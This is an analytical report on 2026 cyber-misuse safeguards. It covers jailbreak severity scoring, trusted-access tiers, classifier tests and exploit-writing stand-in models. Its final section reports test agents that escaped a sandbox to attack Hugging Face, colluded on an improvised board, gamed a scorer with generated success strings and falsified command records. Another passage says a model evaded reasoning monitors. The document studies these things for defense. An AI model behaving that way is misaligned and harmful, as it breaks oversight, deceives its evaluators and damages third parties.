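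The level depends on four scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

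Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 and the other scores don't matter.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging tool that a great many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as serious because it gave the attacker a way into a huge number of systems. A jailbreak that produces essentially the same output today is level 0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

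The Amazon finding would presumably score low for the same reason, if Anthropic is right that Haiku 4.5 could do the same. This calls for some caution about the scale, because Anthropic created it just after losing access to its own product over a bypass it considered minor. Comparing a jailbreak with the available alternatives is still sensible, since an attacker gains little from breaking a safeguard to get what an ordinary model already provides.

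A developer running a stand-in could make the same comparison. Suppose 6% of harmful tasks get through, as in the last row of the invented example, and public models can complete two-thirds of those tasks without any bypass. The classifier's failures would then give attackers something new on 2% of all harmful tasks. Both numbers are worth reporting, because the 6% measures how well the classifier works and the 2% how much its failures matter at the time of the test.

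The second number can fall without any improvement in the safeguard. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests that some outputs will stop counting as high-uplift within a year. If one developer released a strong model without safeguards, the severity of every other developer's jailbreaks would also fall, even though attackers as a group would be better off.

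## Trial releases and trusted-access programs, February to October 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber. Seven months later, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical" (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Safeguards strict enough for such models also hinder security teams, whose work includes writing exploits and studying malware. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore set up programs that loosen the safeguards for people they have vetted.

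### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two conditions for each level, and a model has to meet only one of them:

| Level | One condition | The alternative | Safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Before release |
| Critical | Finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and writes working exploits, with no human help | Given only a broad goal, devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | During development as well |

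A hardened system is one its owners have set up to resist attack. A model that found the missing length check in the photo viewer and exploited it without help would be partway to High. To reach Critical, it would have to do the same in many systems that experts have spent years securing.

Neither level has a corresponding score, so OpenAI combined benchmark results with experts' judgment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed serious vulnerabilities. While working on the new set, Astra found and used two zero-days. In the experts' tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

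Irregular had no success with Astra on fully hardened targets. Both results can be right, since a single success shows that a model can do something even if other testers didn't find a way to get it to.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

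### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, TestingCatalog reported. Individuals verify their identity on the ChatGPT website, and companies apply through their OpenAI representative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026). In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wants to rely on clear criteria and automated identity checks rather than case-by-case decisions about who deserves access, as it explained in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

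After OpenAI approves a user, its classifiers block fewer of that user's requests, so the user can, for example, analyze malware or check that a patch works. OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords, hide from defenders, keep a foothold in someone's system, deploy malware or attack third parties.

Someone who steals an approved account gets the same access as its owner, so since June 1 OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a phishing-resistant login. Companies can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. OpenAI may also limit access for customers who don't let it keep records of their use, or who reach its models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they are doing.

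When OpenAI released Astra in September, it initially reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and companies in the trusted-access program, but OpenAI wouldn't name the companies. Everyone else got a model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

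On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to changes in how it trained the model, so the figures provide little information about the classifiers around it.

### A product built like a stand-in

Customers in the highest tiers of the April program could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more capable at cyber tasks and to refuse less. Its new abilities included analyzing compiled software, the form in which most people install programs. A researcher who has the photo viewer but not its source code could use the model to look for the missing length check.

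Both changes would also make it a plausible stand-in for a somewhat stronger model, if OpenAI ran it behind the safeguards on ordinary GPT-5.4.

OpenAI built GPT-5.4-Cyber for defenders, however, which affects how closely it matches an attacker's model. The company lowered refusals for legitimate security work and had to produce a model customers would want to use, whereas with gpt-oss it tried to remove every refusal and get the highest hacking score it could. The GPT-5.4-Cyber announcement gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much capability the fine-tuning added.

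OpenAI predicted in the same announcement that "versions of" its current safeguards would be sufficient for more powerful models due later in the year. Running GPT-5.4-Cyber against those safeguards would have tested the prediction directly, though only in part. OpenAI has not published such a test. It gave the model to CAISI and AISI to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards, but neither appears to have published the results.

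The prediction is hard to score because "versions of" could cover extensive rebuilding. By September, OpenAI had added classifiers that read activations, trained its models to refuse more reliably, and started tracking high-risk users across conversations. It had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen and test its protections.

### Project Glasswing and a weaker public model

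Anthropic initially withheld its strongest model from the public. In April, it announced Project Glasswing, which let Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in their own products (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). The program began with about 50 members and expanded to about 200 in June (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026).

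The members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. This is good evidence that Mythos models help defenders, but little evidence of whether safeguards could stop attackers, because Anthropic had chosen the members for their defensive work.

A week after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic began its public trial of new safeguards on the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, whose cyber ability it had tried to reduce during training. It also opened the first version of its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could ask for fewer blocks.

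Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 have fairly close scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Huang's newsletter about the Mythos Preview system card gives scores of 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Opus 4.6. A post on the blog jcmunera gives 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 73.1% for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 figure comes only from the blog, so it is less certain. If it is right, Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 despite Anthropic's attempt to reduce the newer model's cyber ability.

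By these numbers, Opus 4.7 can reproduce 88% as many vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview. The gap is far wider on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working exploits. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 15, and Opus 4.7 solved 7. Opus 4.7 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for Mythos Preview when testing whether a safeguard recognizes PoCs, but a poor one for difficult exploits.

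### What the weaker model could show

The best argument for trying safeguards on a public model is that real users send requests no tester would think of. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help find interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request as a cyber violation.

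Suppose a harmless question of this kind comes up once in 100,000 sessions. A laboratory test with 1,000 harmless prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, whereas a million real sessions would include about ten.

Real requests don't come labeled as harmless or harmful, but some applications to the program show Anthropic which blocks were probably mistakes. The error message Helton received linked to the application form, where people whose work Anthropic had blocked could explain who they were and what they needed. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research site, applied at noon one day and was approved by 3:27 that afternoon.

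A trial release gives much better information about false alarms than about missed attacks, because attackers don't report that the safeguards missed them. Anthropic can search its records for missed attacks, but it is likely to find mainly those that resemble attacks it already recognizes.

The trial also can't produce outputs beyond Opus 4.7's ability, however much traffic the model gets. Skilled attackers may not have tried very hard to get past its safeguards, because they had other models of roughly similar ability to choose from, such as GPT-5.4, which scored 66.3% on CyberGym by the blog's account. A public Mythos-class model would give them more reason to try.

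A safeguard that fails on Opus 4.7 does less damage than one that fails on Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could find and fix mistakes while the consequences were still fairly small. It could also practice handling appeals. These are good reasons to run a trial even if it can't establish that the safeguards would hold on a stronger model.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level models, and that as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. That same month, it released Fable 5 with new classifiers. It doesn't appear to have published the false-alarm rate or the number of blocked attacks from the Opus 4.7 trial, so outsiders can't tell how much the trial contributed to those classifiers.

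Anthropic's safeguards may be able to keep up with a modest gain in ability, though the evidence is slight. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests, but with them it did about as well as Opus 4.7. The step up in ability to Mythos Preview was much larger.

Anthropic could fill the trial's main gap without releasing anything, by replaying the stronger model's successful attacks through the classifiers. Its later test of Fable 5's safeguards on exploit sessions came close to this. Together, the trial and the replay would measure false alarms on real users and blocking of strong attacks, but neither shows how skilled attackers would adapt to a stronger public model.

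### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, Anthropic merged the program with Glasswing and divided it into three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can join | What it still blocks or forbids |
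|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Penetration testing, simulated attacks |
| Red Team Access | The above, plus authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations, with up to 75 users each | Actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems |
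| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organizations that Anthropic reviews with the US government, with up to 25 users each | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and other uses forbidden in every tier |

Defense Access covers confirming that an overlong caption crashes the photo viewer, and Red Team Access covers turning that crash into an exploit for an authorized test. Testing the viewer on a power grid's control computers would require Specialized Access.

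The last column mixes rules with automatic blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) says that Anthropic blocks dangerous actions in real time under Red Team Access and that Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes Specialized Access as having no safeguards. If that is accurate, only the rules, vetting and monitoring limit misuse in that tier.

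The checks become stricter with each tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks an individual for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. An in-house red team must provide proof of its employer's security program, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and show certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Its employer must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices and outgoing network traffic.

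An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a more cautious approach to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

### A test of each tier

Anthropic published a test of what the access tiers block. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which has ten challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each challenge five times at each tier.

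| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

According to ETV Bharat, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time without safeguards. Its success rate under Red Team Access was practically the same, at 68%.

These results are unusual in covering blocking, but they come from only ten challenges. The five attempts at each challenge presumably started with the same prompt, so the 50 blocks at the first prompt amount to little more than ten separate observations. That is too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 26%. The prompts were also recognizable as attacks from the start, and a real attacker would probably be more careful.

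Defense Access isn't meant to allow operations like these, so the four successful trials count as safeguard failures. Without safeguards, about 34 of the 50 trials would have succeeded, so the safeguards prevented about 88% of the successes. The published totals don't show how the four successes were spread across challenges. If all four came from one challenge, the tier has trouble with one kind of attack, but if they came from four, an attacker with five tries at each challenge could complete 40% of the set. The totals also don't show how far the 46 blocked trials got before they were blocked.

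The Red Team Access result shows that the tier didn't obstruct the authorized work it is supposed to allow, but not whether the remaining blocks work. Since Anthropic's safeguards blocked nothing, the challenges probably contained no ransomware deployment or attacks on safety systems. A test of the remaining blocks would have to include both.

Anthropic reported no comparable figure for false alarms under Defense Access, such as how often the safeguards interrupt someone analyzing malware. It warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the 46 blocks came from a classifier that distinguishes attack from defense well or from one that blocks a lot of both.

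Anthropic was testing the safeguards on Opus 5.5, the model they protect, so Opus 5.5 wasn't a stand-in. A developer could repeat the test with a stronger or more permissive model and keep each tier's settings the same. The developer would have to label every task separately for each tier, because an exploit that should be blocked under Defense Access should be allowed under Red Team Access.

### Misuse by an approved account

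Once a tier allows exploit development, its classifiers can't stop an approved user from writing exploits for a crime, so the developer has to detect the misuse from the account's pattern of activity. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data for this purpose, and by default, people review what its automated systems flag.

A stand-in could test this monitoring. The developer would set up an approved account for a fictional security firm and have the stand-in do ordinary penetration testing for a few weeks. The stand-in would then start attacking emulated systems that the firm has no permission to test. The people who review flags wouldn't know which account was the test. The developer would record how long they took to notice the attacks and what the stand-in had accomplished by then.

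The stand-in's speed matters as much as its skill. If the reviewers need six hours to stop an account, a model that takes two hours to break into each system would get into three before they acted, and one that takes half an hour would get into twelve. Monitoring that looks adequate for today's model could be too slow for the next one, even if it flags the same behavior.

Some parts of the system would be harder to test this way. Organizations exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the program without data retention, so a result from an ordinary account wouldn't apply to them. OpenAI trained Astra itself to refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk, so replacing Astra with a stand-in also removes that safeguard.

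The choice of stand-in also affects tests of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. As a stand-in for Astra, Sol would therefore give such a monitor more clues than Astra would.

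Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a test of whether its monitoring detects misuse by an approved account. Their published figures measure what the models refuse and what the classifiers block.

Testing with a stand-in model cannot show whether the identity check admitted the right person, because that check relies on documents, references and reviewers' judgment, which are the same whichever model the developer uses. Certifications and published research are better evidence that a team is skilled than that it is honest, and an employee who was honest when admitted can later sell access or lose control of an account.

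Wrongly approving an attacker is much riskier under Red Team Access than under Defense Access. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting approval under false pretenses. With Opus 5.5's results, the chance of being approved and then completing one of the challenges on a single try is 0.4% under Defense Access (0.05 × 0.08) and 3.4% under Red Team Access (0.05 × 0.68). Better classifiers on the public version would not change either number.

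A developer could estimate the 5% only by having people apply with false credentials. The early program approved AppSec Santa, a genuine applicant, in under three and a half hours, but that approval doesn't show how often the program would have turned away an impostor.

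## Training on verified vulnerabilities, June to August 2026

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to carry out cyberattacks in August 2025, the model's score rose too little to distinguish from noise. A year later, researchers at Beihang University and elsewhere nearly doubled another open-weight model's score on CyberGym by training it on real vulnerabilities. If developers can get similar gains with their own models, they could build a stand-in for their next model before it exists. Whether the stand-in would be useful depends on what caused the gain, and on whether a model trained in one skill behaves like a model that is better at everything.

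### From public records to practice tasks

In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe training their model, OpenAegis, to write PoCs. Each practice task needs a vulnerable copy of a program, a patched copy and a description of the flaw, so that the team can apply the same two-run check as CyberGym. ARVO, a collection of bugs that OSS-Fuzz found, packages the two copies together. For other OSS-Fuzz bugs, the team had to search the program's history for the change that fixed the flaw. CVE records, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, were the hardest to convert. They typically give a type of flaw and a range of affected versions. The team discarded tasks that existing models could already solve directly.

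A teacher model, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, then attempted the tasks using a written procedure. The steps were to inspect the program, explore possible inputs, check the evidence and try something else if the check failed. The procedure was the same for every task and contained no answers. Yang and colleagues kept only the successful runs and used SFT to train Qwen 3.5 to imitate them.

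In a successful run on the photo viewer, the teacher might read the code that loads captions, try longer and longer captions, study the crash report and submit a picture that crashes only the unpatched viewer. OpenAegis learns from the whole run, including the failed pictures.

| Model | Size (parameters) | CyberGym tasks solved in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, the base model | 397 billion | 29.6% |
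| GLM 5.2, the teacher | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis | 397 billion | 58.1% |

OpenAegis beat its base model by 28.5 percentage points, GLM 5.2 by 14.8 and Kimi K2.7 by 6.4. Its lead over the base model amounts to about 430 more tasks solved on CyberGym's full set of 1,507. All four models had the same tools and instructions, and none received the written procedure during the test.

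OpenAegis's lead over Kimi is less certain than its gain over Qwen. When a run nears the maximum length the model can read, the scaffold replaces its history with a summary of what the model has found and tried. Without these summaries, OpenAegis scored 52.1%, about the same as Kimi. OpenAegis had learned to resume work from this kind of summary because the teacher's runs used them. Kimi may never have seen one in that form.

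OpenAegis also scored 25 points below Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 83%. The two models probably had different time limits and tools, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Yang and colleagues trained only one model, which solved 29.6% of the tasks before training. It is therefore unclear whether the same training helps a model that already solves five-sixths of the tasks, which a developer building a stand-in for its own next model would need to know.

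### Exploits that nobody ran

Two months earlier, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had reported a mixed result in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*. The team, mostly at the network equipment company Cisco, used Qwen3-8B, a model about a fiftieth the size of OpenAegis. They fine-tuned it on records of about 4,500 vulnerabilities. Published exploits for these vulnerabilities were often incomplete or badly written, so the team had a stronger model rewrite them and explain the reasoning behind each one.

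The test used 68 other vulnerabilities. Forty-six allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine. The other 22 allow path traversal, which means an attacker can get a program to open files outside its intended folder. GPT-5.2 compared each exploit with a published one and scored it out of 26 on eight criteria. Chen and colleagues didn't run the exploits.

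| Kind of vulnerability | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 6.58 | 9.38 |
| Path traversal | 13.53 | 10.18 |

The score for remote code execution rose by 43%, but about two-fifths of the increase came from documentation, avoiding damage and guarding against unintended use. A criminal has little reason to care about these. The score for targeting the right flaw in the right way rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. Reproducibility improved more, by 0.72 points, although a judge that only reads an exploit can't verify that it runs.

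The judge's other scores are another reason for caution. It gave o3 16.96 points for remote code execution but the newer GPT-5 only 4.10, less than the small Qwen model scored before training. GPT-5 had refused more than 82% of exploit requests in the team's early trials, so its low score is more likely due to unwillingness than lack of skill, even though the scores are supposed to exclude refusals.

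A developer who looked only at the first row of the table would miss the fall in path traversal and think the model had become a better stand-in, when it had become a worse one for some of the attacks a classifier should block. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in their training data helped with remote code execution, which often combines several steps, but not with path traversal, where remembering simple patterns is more useful. They didn't test this explanation.

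### Where the gain came from

Real vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's training data lacked, may be better training material than CTF challenges. But neither Yang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues trained the same model on each kind of task and compared the results.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) offers indirect support. It describes a system that combines a fine-tuned model with program analysis, which narrows down the code the model has to consider. The system triggered 187 of 250 real vulnerabilities with no public PoC, so the model can't have copied those answers from the web. A general-purpose model without fine-tuning struggled to write a suitable input even when it had the correct path to the flaw. This suggests that training on closely related examples helps, but it doesn't show that CTF challenges would have helped less.

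OpenAegis is Qwen 3.5 after training, so a stronger base model can't explain the 28.5-point gain. But a stronger base model might explain why Qwen 3.5 could learn from the teacher's runs when similar training had done little for gpt-oss. Testing this would require giving a weaker model the same training and checking whether it gains less.

The evidence is strongest for the teacher's contribution. GLM 5.2 solved 43.3% of tasks in an hour without the written procedure, and 46.5% in 15 minutes with it. If each attempt used its full time, the procedure gave Yang and colleagues 4.3 times as many successful runs per hour (4 × 46.5 / 43.3). GLM made the prescribed evidence checks in 98.4% of runs with the procedure, compared with 0.13% without it. OpenAegis made such checks about once per run and Qwen 3.5 almost never did, though neither had the procedure to refer to.

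The model clearly learned its teacher's habits, but it is less clear how much of its higher score they explain, because Yang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on runs that GLM had completed without the procedure. OpenAI also found with gpt-oss that a capable teacher isn't enough by itself.

Some of what OpenAegis learned has little to do with security. It averaged 5.5 operations per command, compared with 2.7 for Qwen 3.5, and submitted five or more candidate inputs in 2% of runs, down from 10.4%. In a one-hour test, a model that wastes less time will solve more tasks even without new knowledge of vulnerabilities. Poor handling of time limits and tools was also the most common cause of gpt-oss's failures in 2025, so OpenAegis's training may have fixed much the same weakness.

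The remaining explanation, and the most worrying, is that the practice tasks were too much like the test. ARVO supplied 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks (91%), and Yang and colleagues also took practice tasks from it. Their paper describes no step that removes CyberGym's tasks from the training data. ARVO covers more than 6,100 vulnerabilities, so about 22% of a random selection from it would be CyberGym tasks. Even if the team removed them, practice on other bugs in the same programs would teach the model which file formats those programs read and how their code is laid out.

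Other work shows that specialized training can have narrow benefits. When Wang and colleagues introduced CyberGym, they tested models that other teams had fine-tuned for software engineering, and none solved more than 2% of the tasks. *Minerva* (2026), which used RL to train open-weight models to analyze cyber threats for defenders, reports the clearest gains on tasks similar to the automatically checked ones used in training, though scores on some less similar tasks also improved.

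A fairer test of OpenAegis would use vulnerabilities reported after its training data ends, in programs it wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CyberGym's coverage limits their evaluation, and they have yet to evaluate vulnerability repair and question answering as rigorously. So far, their results are good evidence that fine-tuning can help a lot on tasks close to the training data, more than OpenAI's experiment had suggested, but weak evidence that it makes a model a better attacker in general.

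### How far ahead a stand-in has to be

A developer who plans to retest a safeguard in three months needs a less advanced stand-in than one who wants the safeguard to last a year. To calculate the difference, developers need an estimate of how fast models are improving.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures progress by how long a task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates across all the tasks, it estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

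In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The research firm Lyptus Research used a similar method with ten security professionals and got 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If the doubling time is d months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months:

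| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.4 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 5.9 times |

At AISI's February rate, a stand-in for a model a year away would need to handle tasks about six times as long as the current model can. If the current model's horizon were 16 minutes, the stand-in would need a horizon of about an hour and a half.

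The yearly factor of about 6 could easily be too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than the trend predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Halving the doubling time would square the yearly factor, raising it to about 34. A developer who can't rebuild a safeguard quickly would be wise to plan for more than the average rate, because a single release can bring several months of expected progress.

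A model can also improve without a new release. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on an emulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. It also finished a second cyber range that no model had completed before. A stand-in chosen to match an early version of a model could therefore be out of date before the model is released.

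It may be impossible to confirm that a stand-in is far enough ahead. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. In Lyptus's study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours at a 50% success rate. A stand-in six times ahead of them would need a horizon of about 18 hours, longer than any AISI task.

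### Why CyberGym scores don't give the factor

OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym tasks and Qwen 3.5 solved 29.6%. CyberGym doesn't record how long each task would take a person, so these scores don't show whether OpenAegis was one doubling ahead in the length of task it could complete. If the tasks that only OpenAegis solved would take an expert two to three hours, the longest task within reach would have grown by half. If they would take two to twenty hours, it would have grown tenfold, and the scores would be the same.

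OpenAegis's score also can't double again, because that would take it past 100%, whereas the length of tasks a model can do has no such ceiling. Flaws in the benchmark also make differences between high scores harder to interpret. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill.

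The score also depends heavily on the software around the model. The security company NSFOCUS claims 93.6% for its own system running GLM 5.2, the model that scored 43.3% in Yang and colleagues' test. Nobody seems to have checked this figure independently. If it is roughly right, a different scaffold and budget added more points than OpenAegis's training did.

Refusals can distort cyber scores even more. A table from the testing company Vals AI puts GPT-6 Astra at 41% and Qwen 3.8 27B, a far smaller model, at 68%. Restrictions on the public version of Astra probably explain much of the gap, since OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as Critical. A developer who chose between them as stand-ins by score would pick the weaker attacker.

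To get a factor, a developer would have to compare the time horizons of the current model and the stand-in, measured with the same tools and token limit on tasks with known human completion times. Yang and colleagues could do this for Qwen 3.5 and OpenAegis, whose horizons should be short enough to measure with AISI's tasks, but they haven't reported trying.

### A specialist in place of a generalist

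A specialized model might be a poor stand-in even if it solved tasks six times as long, because it would fail differently from a generally stronger model. OpenAegis has learned to trigger crashes by following one routine. A generally stronger model could approach a problem in more ways, some of them quicker or better disguised.

During Yang and colleagues' evaluation, OpenAegis compiled programs with a tool that detects memory errors 1,795 times, compared with 155 times for Qwen 3.5. This habit would bias a test of a misuse classifier in the safeguard's favor, because a classifier that learned to flag it would catch OpenAegis easily. The same classifier could miss a stronger model that didn't need the tool, and flag the many ordinary programmers who use it.

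A specialist may also lack the skills needed for the next stage of an attack. ExploitGym takes some of its vulnerabilities from CyberGym, but Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the programs without the memory checks, because the checks stop a program at the first error, before anyone can exploit it. OpenAegis was trained with the checks on. Nobody appears to have tested whether OpenAegis is better than Qwen 3.5 at turning a vulnerability into an exploit.

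The best reply is that a stand-in only has to resemble the future model in the material the safeguard checks. OpenAegis's fixed routine wouldn't matter for a classifier that is given only finished PoCs, if a stronger model's PoCs would look much the same. A developer can also train several specialists, each on a different kind of attack or with a different teacher, and judge the safeguard by its worst result. The specialists are unlikely to all share the same telltale patterns.

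This makes specialists more useful for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same applies to the safeguards around it. If OpenAegis's working PoCs get past a classifier, it has a real gap, whatever the next model is like, but blocking them all mainly shows that the classifier can stop similar attacks.

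Neither Yang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran their models against a misuse classifier or any other safeguard, so the size of this problem is unknown. A developer could measure it with two existing models, OpenAegis, which is a specialist, and Kimi K2.7, a general-purpose model with a fairly similar CyberGym score. The developer would replay both models' successful sessions on the tasks both had solved through the same classifier, then compare how many it blocked and how early. If it blocked OpenAegis much more often, that would suggest the specialist's habits made it easier to detect, and block rates measured with such stand-ins would overstate how well the safeguard works.

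## When test models reached real systems, July to September 2026

To record a cyber stand-in's attacks, a developer has to let it carry them out without safeguards and with access to tools. Because it runs commands, a gap in the test environment can let it cause the harm the safeguards exist to prevent. A biology stand-in only writes text, which does no harm until someone acts on it in a laboratory.

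In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models it had been testing had attacked real systems. The three organizations were measuring capability, not testing a safeguard, and hadn't built any of the models as stand-ins. But they had switched off the misuse classifiers and given the models tools, much as a developer would for a stand-in.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit-writing tasks, to find out the most they could do. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Neither was a helpful-only model, as far as METR could establish in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

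The agents worked in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could install software through a service that OpenAI hosted and many agents shared. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in that service and reached the internet on July 8. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using flaws in its systems and login credentials that other people had left exposed online. By July 13, they had run commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

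OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside the shared service, and that about 700 joined the attack. Research-model agents made up about 95% of those involved. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board. However, METR counted 533 agents as active on it around the start of the attack, and more than 90% of them took part.

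### What drove the agents

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret strings that count as proof of success. But they knew from the ExploitGym paper that a second check would test whether an exploit used the intended vulnerability, and they expected to fail it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. METR's explanation fits the agents' written reasoning better, since many had already decided that their tasks had no solution.

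OpenAI hadn't switched on the second check. The agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had, so even an execution check would have counted them as successful attackers.

OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around a task's limits, and that the model probed its surroundings more often as one training run went on. A developer who uses RL to build a stand-in could teach it the same habit, particularly if some of the practice tasks are broken.

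The agents also experimented with falsifying their records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small trials, but if a stand-in did this extensively, a developer who replayed its recorded sessions would be testing the classifier on commands the stand-in never ran.

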